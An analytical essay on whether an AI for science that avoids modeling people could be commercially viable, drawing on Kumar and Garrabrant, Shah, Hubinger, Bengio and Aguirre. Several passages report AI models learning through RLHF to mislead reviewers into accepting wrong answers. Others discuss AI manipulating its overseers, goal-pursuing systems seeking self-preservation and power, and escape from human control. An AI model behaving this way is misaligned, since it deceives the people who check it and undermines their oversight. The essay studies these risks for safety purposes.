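# The commercial viability of science-only AI that does not model people

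## What a science-only AI is and what viability means

A science-only AI is an AI system for science, engineering and mathematics that is meant to contain no models of human minds or behavior. Some AI safety researchers favor such systems because they see an AI's understanding of people as a source of danger. The best-known version is "STEM AI", which *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes as a model that learns purely from abstract technical problems. Its developers would use transparency tools to inspect the network's internal workings and check that its reasoning stays on those problems. The similarly named "Scientist AI", proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025), limits the system's capacity to pursue goals and act but does not restrict its subject matter.

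A developer that can afford to train one large system could train a general assistant, such as Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini, which models people as a matter of course and can be sold for any task. Or it could train a science-only AI and sell it to drug companies, chip designers and laboratories. It would then give up the markets for customer service, writing, persuasion, management and advice, and it would still compete for technical customers with general assistants, which also do science and engineering. The science-only AI would be safer, but most of the people who benefit from that safety would not be the developer's customers.

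### Human models and the reasons to avoid them

A human model is any representation inside an AI system, explicit or implicit, of what people want, believe, approve of or will do. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) describes an explicit one, Centaur, which predicts how people choose in psychology experiments. Centaur is a language model further trained on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 participants. Implicit human models are much more common. A system trained to predict human writing learns a good deal about what the writers knew and wanted, even if its engineers never intended it to, because that information improves its predictions.

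*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the fullest argument for doing without human models. It distinguishes what people want on reflection from the procedures they use to judge whether they are getting it, such as giving approval after a quick look. A human model captures the judging procedure, so an AI that optimizes for it may satisfy the judges but miss what they wanted. This is an example of Goodhart's law, under which a measure becomes less reliable once someone aims at it.

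Kumar and Garrabrant give the example of engineers using an AI to design a mass transit system for a new city. The engineers are not certain that the AI is safe, so they run it in isolation on data about an invented city, and then on data about a much stranger one. Each time it returns a sensible-looking network with supporting arguments and metrics. Kumar and Garrabrant think that whether the engineers should now trust it with the real city depends on how much it knows about them. If it knows about trains, streets and travel times but nothing about its reviewers, a design that looks good probably is good, because the system had no other way to make it look good. If it also models the reviewers, their review is no longer an independent check, because the system may have found a design that appeals to them, and a bad design that looks good can be easier to produce than a good one.

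Leaving out human models does not fully remove this problem. Engineers who keep reworking a system until a design passes also slowly select for designs that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker because it acts once per round of debugging rather than throughout training.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the loss of independence in two small language models. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model for answers that human raters, or a model trained to imitate them, would approve. On questions about long passages, reviewers with three minutes per answer accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before this training and 65.1% after it, while the models' accuracy barely changed. If half of all answers were right and reviewers accepted all the right ones, an accepted answer would be right 71%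 of the time before the training and 61% after.

In the programming half of the same experiment, the researchers rewarded a program for passing its two simplest tests instead of training on human ratings. They chose this reward because their reviewers tended to check programs in much the same way. Reviewers' acceptance of wrong programs still rose by 18.3 percentage points. So a science-only AI might fool its auditors without knowing any psychology if its developers trained it to pass the same kind of check they later used to audit it.

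Manipulation is a more direct worry. A system with a good psychological model could work out which mistakes its overseers tend to make, which loopholes they would miss and how they would react to its behavior. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that systems that model people are very close, in the space of possible designs, to systems that manipulate them, so a small deviation from the first could produce the second.

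They also expect the worst outcomes of ordinary bugs to be worse in an AI that models people. If an error, such as a plus sign that should have been a minus, leaves an AI pursuing the wrong objective, they would rather that objective concern puzzles than human wishes. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) reports a real case. A bug reversed the sign of the reward and also the sign of the term that normally keeps the output close to natural language. Reversing the reward alone would usually have produced incoherent text. With both reversed, the model kept writing fluently but optimized for negative sentiment, and the result was "not gibberish but maximally bad output". A system with no information about human preferences has no preference-based reward to reverse.

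Kumar and Garrabrant offer this as a reason for caution, not as a decisive case, and they list several difficulties in building anything useful without human models.

Their objection is to modeling people's minds, not their bodies. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind model that takes in a stretch of DNA a million letters long and predicts thousands of measurements along it, such as where genes are active and how cells splice the RNA copies. Its training data came from human and mouse genomes and contains no record of what anyone wants or believes. A virtual heart doesn't need that information either. *AI in the EP lab* explains that engineers build one by turning a patient's CT or MRI scans into a three-dimensional mesh, marking the scar tissue and setting the values that govern how electrical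 signals travel. They can then stimulate the virtual heart to find the circuits that might sustain an irregular rhythm. *From polygenic risk to digital twins* describes a retrospective study in which such simulations picked treatment sites that matched the ones doctors had identified.

In practice, ordinary technical work includes tasks on both sides of the boundary. A drug company can simulate how a pill lowers blood pressure without modeling human behavior, but it also needs to forecast how many patients will stop taking the pill. Even the transit planner would have to predict where passengers want to go.

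### Strict, filtered and use-restricted versions

How a developer tries to keep human models out determines how much it has left to sell.

The strict version trains on no material from which it could learn about people. That excludes nearly all writing, including textbooks, because textbook writers guess what readers will find hard. It could still train on measurements, genomes, molecular structures, physical simulations and formal mathematics. AlphaGenome gives an idea of what such a system could offer, and others might sell protein structures, machine-checkable proofs, circuit layouts or candidate materials. A strict system could not discuss a problem in English, so each customer would need specialists to put the problem into the right form and interpret the result. The exclusion would also never be perfect because, as Kumar and Garrabrant concede, even abstract puzzles carry some information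 about the people who set them.

The filtered version trains on technical text from which its developer has removed material about people's minds and conduct. It could read papers, write code and answer an engineer's questions in prose, so its market would be far larger. The evidence that filtering can work comes from other subjects. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medicine from language models while keeping biology. They trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and used a classifier to hide individual tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of discarding whole documents. The largest filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical examination questions, while losing a little in biology and nothing noticeable in other subjects. On medical text, the best of them only matched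 an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation, and this handicap grew with model size. The *Deep Ignorance* paper, which used safe stand-ins for bioweapons knowledge, had a similar result. Its filtered models did just as well on most other tasks, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025).

Medicine is easier to filter out than people, though, because it has its own vocabulary and journals. Beliefs and wishes run through all prose, even technical prose. Researchers write introductions to win over referees, and programmers write comments to warn the next programmer about a likely misunderstanding. These traces may be enough for a model to learn from. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, learned basic French from scattered French phrases in English documents. Neither filtering project tried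 to remove an understanding of people, so the case for the filtered version rests on analogy, and a filter strict enough to catch every trace might leave little readable text.

The use-restricted version is a general model that its developer sells only for technical tasks. It is the easiest version to build and could do any technical job a general assistant can. OpenAI already sells something close to it. GPT-Rosalind, launched in April 2026, helps approved organizations review evidence, form hypotheses and plan experiments in biology. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) lists Amgen and Moderna among the customers. OpenAI opened it to eligible organizations worldwide in September and set published prices from October 5. An updated model, according to OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*, combines the coding and tool-use abilities of GPT-5.5, a general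 model, with greater strength in chemistry and genomics. It scores modestly higher than GPT-5.5, with 27.5% against 25.1% on OpenAI's medicinal chemistry test and 63.2% against 55.8% on its test of laboratory work. OpenAI restricts access to prevent biological misuse and does not claim to have removed the system's models of people.

Restricting sales does almost nothing to support the safety argument. The system still contains models of people, so it can still fit its answers to its reviewers, and a bug can still make it act on what it has learned about them. The developer can't easily remove these models afterwards either, since Rathi and Radford write that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it. When they used a leading method to make a finished model forget its medical ability, an attacker could restore that ability with about a thirteenth of the retraining that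 their best filtered model required. A developer therefore has to choose before training begins, because it cannot build a general assistant, see how the market responds and then convert it into a science-only AI.

### Three tests of viability

The version with the widest range of products thus protects least, and the strict version, which should protect most, has the narrowest range. Whether the strict or the filtered version could cover its costs depends first on how those costs divide into fixed and marginal costs. Training is a fixed cost, which the developer pays once regardless of how many customers it has. The marginal cost is the cost of serving one more request, mostly computing time. With a fixed cost F, a price p per request and a marginal cost c, the developer breaks even at F / (p − c) requests. If training costs $1 billion and each request earns two cents more than it costs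 to serve, the developer needs 50 billion requests to break even. Giving up half the market does not lower F unless a narrower system is also cheaper to train.

Income also depends on who benefits from the system's results. A spillover is value that others get from a discovery without paying the discoverer, as when a rival laboratory reads a published result and builds on it. Appropriability is how much of a discovery's value the discoverer can collect as income. If appropriability is low, a science-only AI could be worth a great deal to the world and still lose money every year.

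"Viable" can mean three things. The least demanding is cost recovery, which means that revenue over the system's life covers training and running costs. Investor preference is a stricter standard, under which an investor would choose the science-only AI over a general assistant. Survival against rivals means that the system still covers its costs once other companies sell general assistants to the same customers.

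A science-only AI can recover its costs and still fail to attract investors or withstand competition. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on training one and earns $1.5 billion from it after running costs, for a profit of $500 million. An investor would still turn it down if the same $1 billion, put into a general assistant, would earn $4 billion. If a rival's assistant can do the chemistry and also write the report for the board, customers may buy only the assistant, and the developer would lose money if its earnings fell to $800 million.

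Hubinger draws a related distinction between training competitiveness and performance competitiveness. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a lead could train a system in a given way without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system would fill the economic roles for which people want advanced AI. Hubinger calls this one of the biggest sticking points for STEM AI, while allowing that problems such as protein folding could bring enormous gains. A system that is cheap to train could still do badly on performance competitiveness if most buyers had little use for it.

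The remedy for a science-only AI that is not commercially viable depends on why it falls short. If it covers its costs but returns too little for investors, it needs only an owner with another motive, such as a foundation or a developer worried about safety. If it cannot cover its costs even without competition, someone has to subsidize it for as long as it runs. If it could cover its costs from technical revenue but loses its customers to general assistants, it might be saved by a subsidy, or by a rule or agreement that keeps those assistants out of its market.

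## The case that no developer would choose to build it

In 2019 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied to Kumar and Garrabrant's case against human models. He rejected their recommendation without disputing their reasoning. He argued that an AI without human models would be much less useful, and that somebody would build the more useful kind first. Together those claims are the best reason to expect that no developer will choose a science-only AI.

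### How much an AI has to know about what people want

Shah begins with the enormous range of things an AI system could do, most of which its users would not want. Someone has to give the system enough information to pick out useful behavior. Shah measures this information in bits. Each bit halves the range of possibilities, so picking out one of N equally likely possibilities takes log₂ N bits.

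Suppose an AI has to choose the floor plan of a new laboratory from a million candidates. The choice takes about 20 bits of information, since a million is close to 2²⁰. The technical specification, with its rules for floor loads, ventilation and fire exits, might supply 12 of those bits, which would leave about 250 plans. These all meet the specification but differ in matters such as whether the chemists can talk to each other without crossing a corridor, so the last eight bits depend on what the staff would like. A general assistant can guess much of that, but a science-only AI would leave people to choose among the 250 plans.

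An architect could probably review 250 plans. But if there had been a trillion plans to choose from, the same 12 bits would have left about 244 million.

The system must also interpret the information correctly. Shah gives the example of a rule that tells an AI to prefer plans with little impact on the world, which provides only a few bits of information. He worries that in a version strong enough to prevent every catastrophe, those few bits would settle the whole question and the AI would never do anything. A developer therefore can't make up for missing information by making the rules stricter.

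Shah argues that the most useful systems will be those that take in the most information about what people want and interpret it correctly. But a system with a good idea of what people want understands people very well, so it can model them, at least implicitly. Keeping human models out therefore limits how much of this information a system can take in, which Shah concludes puts an artificial ceiling on performance. He illustrated this by comparing Apple's Siri, as it was in 2019, with Samantha, the AI companion in the film *Her*.

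Shah's argument is weakest where it moves from knowing what people want to understanding people. A program that plays Go has an exact definition of which final positions count as a win. This gives it a great deal of information about what its users want from it but none about the users themselves, because somebody wrote the rules down. Shah's step holds only for information that nobody has written down and that the system has to infer from other information about people, which in the laboratory example means the last eight bits. Shah made a similar possible exception for tools that work from formal specifications, though he expected their usefulness to have an upper limit.

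### Why one developer's restraint would not be enough

Shah thought that engineers probably could build AI without human models. His second objection was that avoiding human models helps only if nobody builds the most useful systems before researchers have solved the problems that human models cause. A company that gave up human models on its own would risk losing customers to companies that kept them, and the dangerous systems would exist anyway.

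He allowed two exceptions. One is very strong global coordination, in which every capable developer holds back even though each would gain by breaking the agreement while the others kept it. The other is a sudden leap in AI capability that puts one actor, or a group with shared aims, far enough ahead to stop everyone else. That actor or group could then decide alone not to build the most useful systems.

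Shah doubted that a science-only AI could put anyone in that dominant position. Without human models, it could not consider how governments or the public would respond to its actions. People would have to devise the plan, and the AI could contribute only narrow powers, such as a new technology. He thought achieving dominance this way would be particularly difficult, though he admitted he had no strong argument for that beyond intuition.

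Neither exception describes a company choosing a product to sell. A reader of a later conversation between Garrabrant and Shah asked why AI companies would use such methods instead of whatever gave the best results fastest and most cheaply. Shah answered that he and Garrabrant both knew about these incentives and probably roughly agreed on their strength. He imagined Garrabrant would say that they were hard to overcome, but that any plan for safe AI involves some hard step.

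An earlier proposal met the same objection. *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, describes an AI that understands objects and technology extremely well but may model minds only in a few approved ways. The entry calls this a very severe restriction, but one of the few that might make an AI safer and still leave it able to do something important. A commenter replied that it would be "shocking" if people accepted "such a massive efficacy hit" for the sake of safety. The commenter also doubted that the restriction would add much safety, because an AI that became dangerous as soon as it started thinking about people would have a deep flaw that would probably cause trouble in some other way.

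### The difficulties that Kumar and Garrabrant concede

Kumar and Garrabrant anticipated much of this. *Thoughts on Human Models* lists four difficulties, and each would cost a developer something.

The first problem, which they call usefulness, is that without human models inside the system, somebody has to turn each useful task into a well-specified one that does not depend on people. They write that even if theorem proving or atomically precise manufacturing were solved, it is unclear how to get from there to a better future. A company's customers would therefore have to know exactly what to ask for.

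Specifying tasks for a science-only AI would be difficult because people who try to write down exactly what they want usually leave something out. Partly for this reason, AI researchers have moved toward vaguer, higher-level instructions that leave the machine to work out the details, and Kumar and Garrabrant find it hard to see how a machine could do that without modeling people. A customer of a science-only AI might have to hire someone to write the specification, whereas a customer of a general assistant can type a sentence and correct the result.

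A science-only AI could perform worse even when the specification is perfectly clear. For some tasks, the best approach may be to copy part of how people think, and that part may contain information about human preferences that developers cannot easily separate out.

The remaining difficulty is that implicit human models can enter a system even through abstract puzzles. A developer could therefore accept all these drawbacks and still be unable to promise the system's main selling point, that it contains no human models.

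Garrabrant came to think that the lack of an alternative had hurt the proposal most. In *2019 review voting results*, a 2021 discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, he wrote that he had been pushing the idea for a few years and had no good answer when people asked what to do instead. He then sketched a plan that he called unrealistic. Researchers would build an AI that can do science and engineering without human models, have it work out how to turn Jupiter into a computer, and use that computer to run some safe method that needs almost unlimited processing power. The plan gives a reason to want a science-only AI but leaves open who would pay for one.

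### The 2021 conversation between Garrabrant and Shah

Garrabrant and Shah discussed the question in February 2021. By then, Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding human models was the difficulty of supervision. He said overseers would find it very hard to tell an AI that models people to help them from one that models people to manipulate them. With perhaps 20 years of work, they might learn to tell whether an AI is thinking about physics or about people. He therefore wanted to forbid all thinking about people, and hoped that enough useful thinking would still be allowed.

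Shah agreed with more of this than his 2019 reply might suggest. He accepted that supervision is harder when a system's proper work is close to manipulation, and he favored steering AI toward physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. He had held that how much a system models people depends mainly on its task, not on where its training feedback comes from. During the conversation he came to accept that a system learns more about people when they give feedback on its reasoning as well as its results. He put the increase at tenfold for a physics system, a number he said he had made up, and at about 1% for a sales system. A science-only developer might therefore have to give up feedback on reasoning, which Shah considered a serious loss.

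Shah had little doubt that AI could do some superhuman scientific work without human models, citing AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. But he would have bet against a system that reasons well about science in general. It would have to discover how to reason by a process like evolution, and he thought learning from people would be much easier. Garrabrant was less sure that an AI could learn so much from human reasoning. If Shah is right, a strict version of science-only AI would either cost more to train than a general assistant or reason less well.

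Shah judged the approach unlikely to succeed and probably uncompetitive. He thought training AI on the judgments of people who have AI helpers was more than a hundred times as likely to work, so he would not have put resources into avoiding human models. Garrabrant had no plan he considered likely to work, so he wanted researchers to try many different ones. Shah also expected the safety advantage to disappear as systems improved, because a science-only AI far more intelligent than people might seek more resources, learn about the people in its way and act against them. Garrabrant replied that he did not want anyone to rely on such systems forever.

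### Technical tasks that come with a complete specification

Shah's argument about bits does not apply where a written specification already defines success. Formal mathematics is the clearest case, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes a project that included a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Given that statement, a computer can accept or reject any proposed proof written in Lean without any information about what people want.

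People still have to choose the statement to be proved or disproved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gives AI systems 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős to prove or disprove in Lean. Bloom picked them from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. Where a problem was ambiguous, he chose the version that best captured its "spirit", and where software had translated a problem into Lean, he checked the translation against the original. After that, the AI systems needed no further information about what he or Erdős had in mind.

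Without that preparation, a correct answer may be useless. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran a research agent built on Google's Gemini on 700 Erdős problems that a public database listed as open. Of the 200 answers that mathematicians graded as definitely right or wrong, 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of those, about one in five, addressed the problem as intended. In Shah's terms, the problem statements lacked a little over two bits of information (log₂ 63/13 ≈ 2.3).

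Most of the missing information could have been written down. The agent often misread technical terms because nobody had given it the database's conventions. In at least one case, though, Erdős had misstated his own problem in print, and the team learned this only by consulting outside experts. The agent ran on Gemini, a general model trained on plenty of human writing, so a general assistant's ability to model people does not guarantee that it will understand what a customer meant.

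The argument also does not apply to many prediction and simulation tasks, such as running a virtual heart. Laboratory measurements can show whether AlphaFold has predicted a protein's shape correctly. The specification is more likely to be incomplete when a customer wants a design, because someone has to say which designs are good.

Given a finished circuit and the factory's rules, chip design software can check whether a layout is allowed and estimate its speed, area and power use, but those rules don't show whether the chip will do what its buyer needs. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Trouble Ahead For IC Verification*, Arturo Salz of Synopsys, which makes chip design software, says specification issues cause upwards of 60% of respins, the revised chips a company has to manufacture because an earlier version was faulty. He counts both engineers misreading the specification and companies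 changing it halfway through. Harry Foster of Siemens, writing about a 2022 industry survey, ranked design errors first among the causes of functional flaws, but added that engineers often complain of changing, incorrect and incomplete specifications.

Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* reports that the share of chips that work the first time fell from about 30% historically to 14% in a 2024 survey. Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* reports a further decline and finds no single cause, so incomplete specifications may explain only part of it. An AI could arrange circuits without modeling people, but it would have much more trouble doing the whole job that way, starting from the customer's first request.

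Even a complete specification gives a science-only AI no advantage over a general assistant, which can work from the same specification. Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI systems with a budget of $300 per problem, and only GPT-6 Astra, a general model from OpenAI, solved any. They also mention that the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5, another general model, to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra. Unless specialization made it cheaper or better, a science-only AI would not attract extra technical customers to make up for the markets its developer gave up. Those markets matter even more if the researchers Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett are right that most of AI's value lies outside research.

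## The cases that it could pay, be sponsored or be required

Hubinger wrote that solving purely technical problems, such as protein folding or the development of nanotechnology, might bring economic gains that "could easily surpass those from any other form of advanced AI". He accepted that confining an AI to such problems could massively limit its uses. If he is right about the gains, a science-only AI might still pay for itself.

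Two other positions assume that a science-only AI would not be profitable. A sponsor might fund one for its safety or its discoveries, as donors already fund the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's work on Scientist AI. Or governments might forbid the systems that would otherwise take its customers, as the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes. Neither Bengio nor Aguirre argues for an AI that does not model people, so their arguments need some adjustment to apply to one.

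### Hubinger's case for technical work

Hubinger writes that STEM AI might be a perfectly acceptable substitute for other advanced AI if the goal of building advanced AI is to get benefits such as cures for major illnesses. A health ministry or a medical foundation might well have that goal. A company also needs income, and Hubinger neither estimates the gains nor discusses how much of them a developer could collect. His argument therefore supports the claim that STEM AI could be worth more to the world than a general assistant, but not the claim that it would earn more.

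Hubinger was also unsure how much training would cost, which depends on how hard technical problems are for machine learning compared with subjects such as language. By 2020 researchers had made significant progress on theorem proving and protein folding, but he thought it was still unclear how well their methods would work on harder problems.

STEM AI has another disadvantage, which matters most to the safety-conscious developers who would otherwise like it best. They may want their first advanced AI to help make the second one safe. Hubinger says that every other proposal on his list could help with this to some extent, but STEM AI could not, because it is safe only as long as it does not think about people, including how to align other AI systems with them. It might even make matters worse by producing technology that helps others build advanced AI without matching progress on safety.

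Hubinger suggests two ways around this. The gains from STEM AI might put its owner so far ahead that it could invest heavily in aligning other kinds of AI, though Shah doubted that a science-only AI could give anyone such a lead. Or the system could concentrate on technologies that might help with alignment, such as whole-brain emulation (running a copy of a person's brain on a computer). Hubinger found it quite unclear whether that would be possible or useful. A working emulation would also be an extremely detailed human model, which the developer had set out to avoid.

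### What the leaders of AI companies say about science

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made the most detailed case for science as a source of AI's benefits. *Machines of Loving Grace*, his 2024 essay, lists the five areas that excite him most, beginning with biology and neuroscience. He predicts that biologists could make 50 to 100 years of progress in the five to 10 years after sufficiently powerful AI arrives. In September 2026 he said AI could help cure most diseases within five to 10 years, according to *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, 2026).

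Amodei bases the prediction on his estimate that biologists make about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of the field's progress. A tiny number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, and often later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei infers that talent is scarcer than laboratory time or money, and that AI could make such discoveries at least 10 times as often. At that rate, five to 10 years would bring 50 to 100 years of progress. He says the speedup could be larger, but he is very skeptical of 100 years of progress in one year, because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

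A science-only AI could not do everything this prediction requires. Amodei has in mind a "virtual biologist" that does nearly everything biologists do, and he says the most common misunderstanding of his view is that he means a tool for analyzing data. The virtual biologist would also tell people which experiments to run, as the head of a laboratory tells graduate students. A science-only AI might propose the experiments, but managing the people who run them is human-facing work, meaning work whose quality depends on understanding, persuading, advising or coordinating people. Amodei also expects some progress in mental health to come from better behavioral treatments, and he imagines an AI coach that studies how its user deals with others.

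Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, describes something closer to a science-only AI. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he says the most important near-term use of AI is improving health, followed by work on energy, climate and the environment. He looks for problems with an enormous number of possible solutions, a clear objective, and enough data or a good enough simulator to learn which solutions are plausible. An average protein, for example, could fold into roughly 10³⁰⁰ shapes. In Shah's terms, picking out one would take about 1,000 bits if all were equally likely, and none of those bits are about what people want. Hassabis also expects human experts to supply the hypotheses for the next decade or so, and a science-only AI could fit into that division of labor.

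Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, writes in *Three Observations* (2025) that much faster scientific progress "may surpass everything else" among the effects of artificial general intelligence. He also compares AI to the transistor, which spread through almost all of the economy and whose makers few people think about. The product he describes at greatest length is a software engineering agent, and he then imagines similar agents in every field of knowledge work. In *The Gentle Singularity*, he suggests that the most significant thing about advanced AI may be its use in speeding up AI research. A science-only AI might be good at that, but its customers would include the companies that build general assistants, which is close to the outcome Hubinger feared.

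All three men made these claims while leading organizations that develop general assistants. Hassabis has since stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and the chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. Cures are a more attractive advertisement for an AI company than automated customer service, and Amodei himself warns that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they talk about benefits.

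Business Chief's *Inside Google Deepmind's CEO's Plans For The Future of AI* quotes Hassabis as saying that the company's "economic engines" have to work so that it can fund projects like AlphaFold and give the results away. The article also describes his plans for a "universal assistant" on phones, browsers and smart glasses. Economists call this a cross-subsidy, where income from one product pays for another. His statement suggests that he does not expect science to support itself, at least when the company gives the results away. But the companies' choice of products is weaker evidence than it looks. A general assistant can also do science, so none of these companies has had to choose between the two.

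In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Barnett dispute the view that research will be AI's main contribution, which they say influential people hold without any rigorous economic argument. They agree that a technology that could automate all research, and did nothing else, would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual economic growth, but they expect broader automation to be worth more. If they are right on both points, a science-only AI might earn back its costs and still lose investors to a general assistant. Hubinger's argument would persuade investors only if research were worth more than AI's other uses and the developer of a science-only AI could collect enough of that value.

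### Paying for safety or for discoveries

A sponsor that values a system for its own reasons does not need it to make a profit. AlphaFold is an example, and it fits even the strict version of science-only AI. DeepMind trained it on about 150,000 protein structures that biologists had worked out over 30 to 40 years, then spent a year predicting the shapes of 200 million proteins. DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute put the predictions in a free database. But AlphaFold does one kind of task, so it is weak evidence about whether a sponsor would pay for a system meant to reason about science in general.

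In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left to co-found Discovery Loop, which has the broader aim of automating research in machine learning, science and engineering. It is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as a duty to its shareholders. Alphabet is a founding investor and will supply computing power. According to Nolan, Dean said that working outside a public company leaves room for decisions that may not be in its purest financial interests. Discovery Loop wants many of the same customers and results as a developer of science-only AI would, but its purpose of speeding up research gives it no particular reason to avoid modeling people.

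Bengio's reason is safety. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit research organization in Montréal that runs on donations, to develop AI without the commercial pressure to build autonomous agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which he co-wrote, argues that the main danger comes from AI systems that pursue goals, because nobody knows how to specify those goals safely and almost any goal gives a system reasons to preserve itself and gain power. Since the probability of a catastrophe is unknown but the harm would be extreme, the paper invokes the precautionary principle and proposes a system that explains the world without acting in it. It describes three uses for this Scientist AI: helping researchers make discoveries, checking the actions that other AI systems propose, and helping to design more intelligent AI safely.

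*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose central component, the Predictor, would learn to estimate how likely a statement is to be true, given all the evidence in its training data. Before training, a separate process sorts that data, treating direct measurements and proven theorems as facts, and newspaper articles only as evidence that someone made certain claims on a certain date. Training depends only on this fixed data and the Predictor's starting assumptions, never on what happens after somebody uses an answer, so it does not directly reward the Predictor for steering people.

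A safety check then decides whether to release each answer. The Predictor estimates the probability of a specified harm if the system answers, p, and if it stays silent, q. The system withholds the answer if

ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(q / (1 − q)) > α

where α is a threshold that people set in advance. If answering would raise the probability of harm from 0.1% to 1%, the left side is about 2.3, so a threshold of 2 would block the answer.

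This design is very different from an AI without human models. To judge whether an article is true, the Predictor has to assess whether its author was mistaken, flattering someone or lying. To estimate harm, it has to predict what people would do with an answer. Bengio and colleagues say that an honest Predictor models other agents' planning and deception. They want to remove the goals that would lead a system to use this knowledge against people, whereas Kumar and Garrabrant want to remove the knowledge.

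Bengio's Scientist AI could make forecasts about people and be sold to the makers of general agents as a safety component. A science-only AI would compete with those agents for technical customers, and it could not detect when one was manipulating its user. A sponsor with a fixed sum to spend on safer AI might therefore choose Scientist AI as the more useful design.

LawZero shows that donors will support research into a safer design before it has customers. It is less clear whether they would pay to train and run a large finished system. Bengio and colleagues have specified what the sorting process must achieve but have not yet given a complete algorithm for it. Their safety proof also depends on assumptions about training that a working system would have to satisfy.

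### Rules that bind every developer

Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, would change the market itself. His essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) argues that the danger lies in systems that combine high intelligence, generality (competence across many kinds of task) and autonomy (the ability to pursue goals without much supervision). AlphaFold is extremely capable at one task but has neither generality nor autonomy, so people can use it as a tool. Aguirre argues that a system with all three properties could replace people and escape their control, and that companies racing each other will not stop before they build one.

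He therefore wants governments to cap the computing power that developers may use to train and run AI. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would also face strict liability, so they would be liable for harm even if nobody could prove negligence. Narrower or more passive tools would face lighter rules, and Aguirre thinks they could provide much of what people hope for from AI, including medical and scientific advances.

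Others make a similar distinction. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes innovative AI tools but calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* lists restricting an AI's knowledge to one field as one way to reduce the risk from autonomous systems.

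Shah thought global coordination might make restraint worthwhile. A rule of this kind could provide that coordination, because no company could win customers by ignoring the rule.

But Aguirre does not draw the line where a science-only developer would need it, between AI that models people and AI that does not. A chatbot that answers any question but takes no action is intelligent and general without being very autonomous, so it might remain legal. It could still do the chemistry and write the report for the board. A narrow program that writes persuasive advertisements might also remain legal, although it would rely heavily on models of people. A cap on computing power would apply to a science-only AI as much as to its rivals.

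To protect the market for science-only AI, governments would have to directly restrict AI systems from modeling people or keep general assistants out of technical work. A restriction on modeling people would be much harder to enforce than a cap on computing power. Inspectors can count chips and estimate how much computation a training run used, but they have no comparable way to measure how much a system knows about people.

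### The factual questions behind the disagreement

Shah, Hubinger, Bengio and Aguirre disagree partly about how much risk is acceptable, which evidence alone cannot settle. The rest of their disagreement depends on ten questions of fact.

1. How much paid work and AI revenue depends on understanding people? The answer determines a science-only AI's addressable revenue, the part of present AI revenue that it could in principle earn. Shah's objection becomes stronger as that part gets smaller.
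2. Can an AI write commercial software without modeling the people who will use it? If it can't, a science-only AI would lose much of a market that looks technical.
3. Is automating research worth more than automating other work? Hubinger thinks it could be, while Erdil and Barnett expect most of the value to come from other work.
4. How much of a discovery's value can the discoverer collect? A low share would weaken the case for investors and strengthen the case for sponsors.
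5. Have companies that use AI to discover drugs and materials made money from it?
6. Have sellers of chip design and engineering software built lasting businesses on technical customers alone, and did they need to understand those customers to do it?
7. Could a developer recover the cost of one training run by selling the system in many technical markets, or would each market need expensive work of its own?
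8. Would a company keep paying for a science-only AI out of a general assistant's revenue? Even if it did, the assistant would still exist, along with the risks that the science-only AI was supposed to avoid.
9. Would governments and donors pay enough, and for long enough, to support a system that cannot support itself?
10. Could an agreement to give up general assistants last if each developer or country would gain by breaking it while the others kept it? Aguirre's approach depends on this more than on any estimate of technical revenue.

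## How much paid work and AI revenue depends on understanding people

Shah's objection relies partly on the premise that most paid work depends on understanding people. The evidence for that premise is mixed. Jobs that involve dealing with people have grown in number since 1980, and most of what people ask ChatGPT has little to do with science or engineering. But some of the customers who pay most for AI use it to write code.

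### Social skill in the labor market

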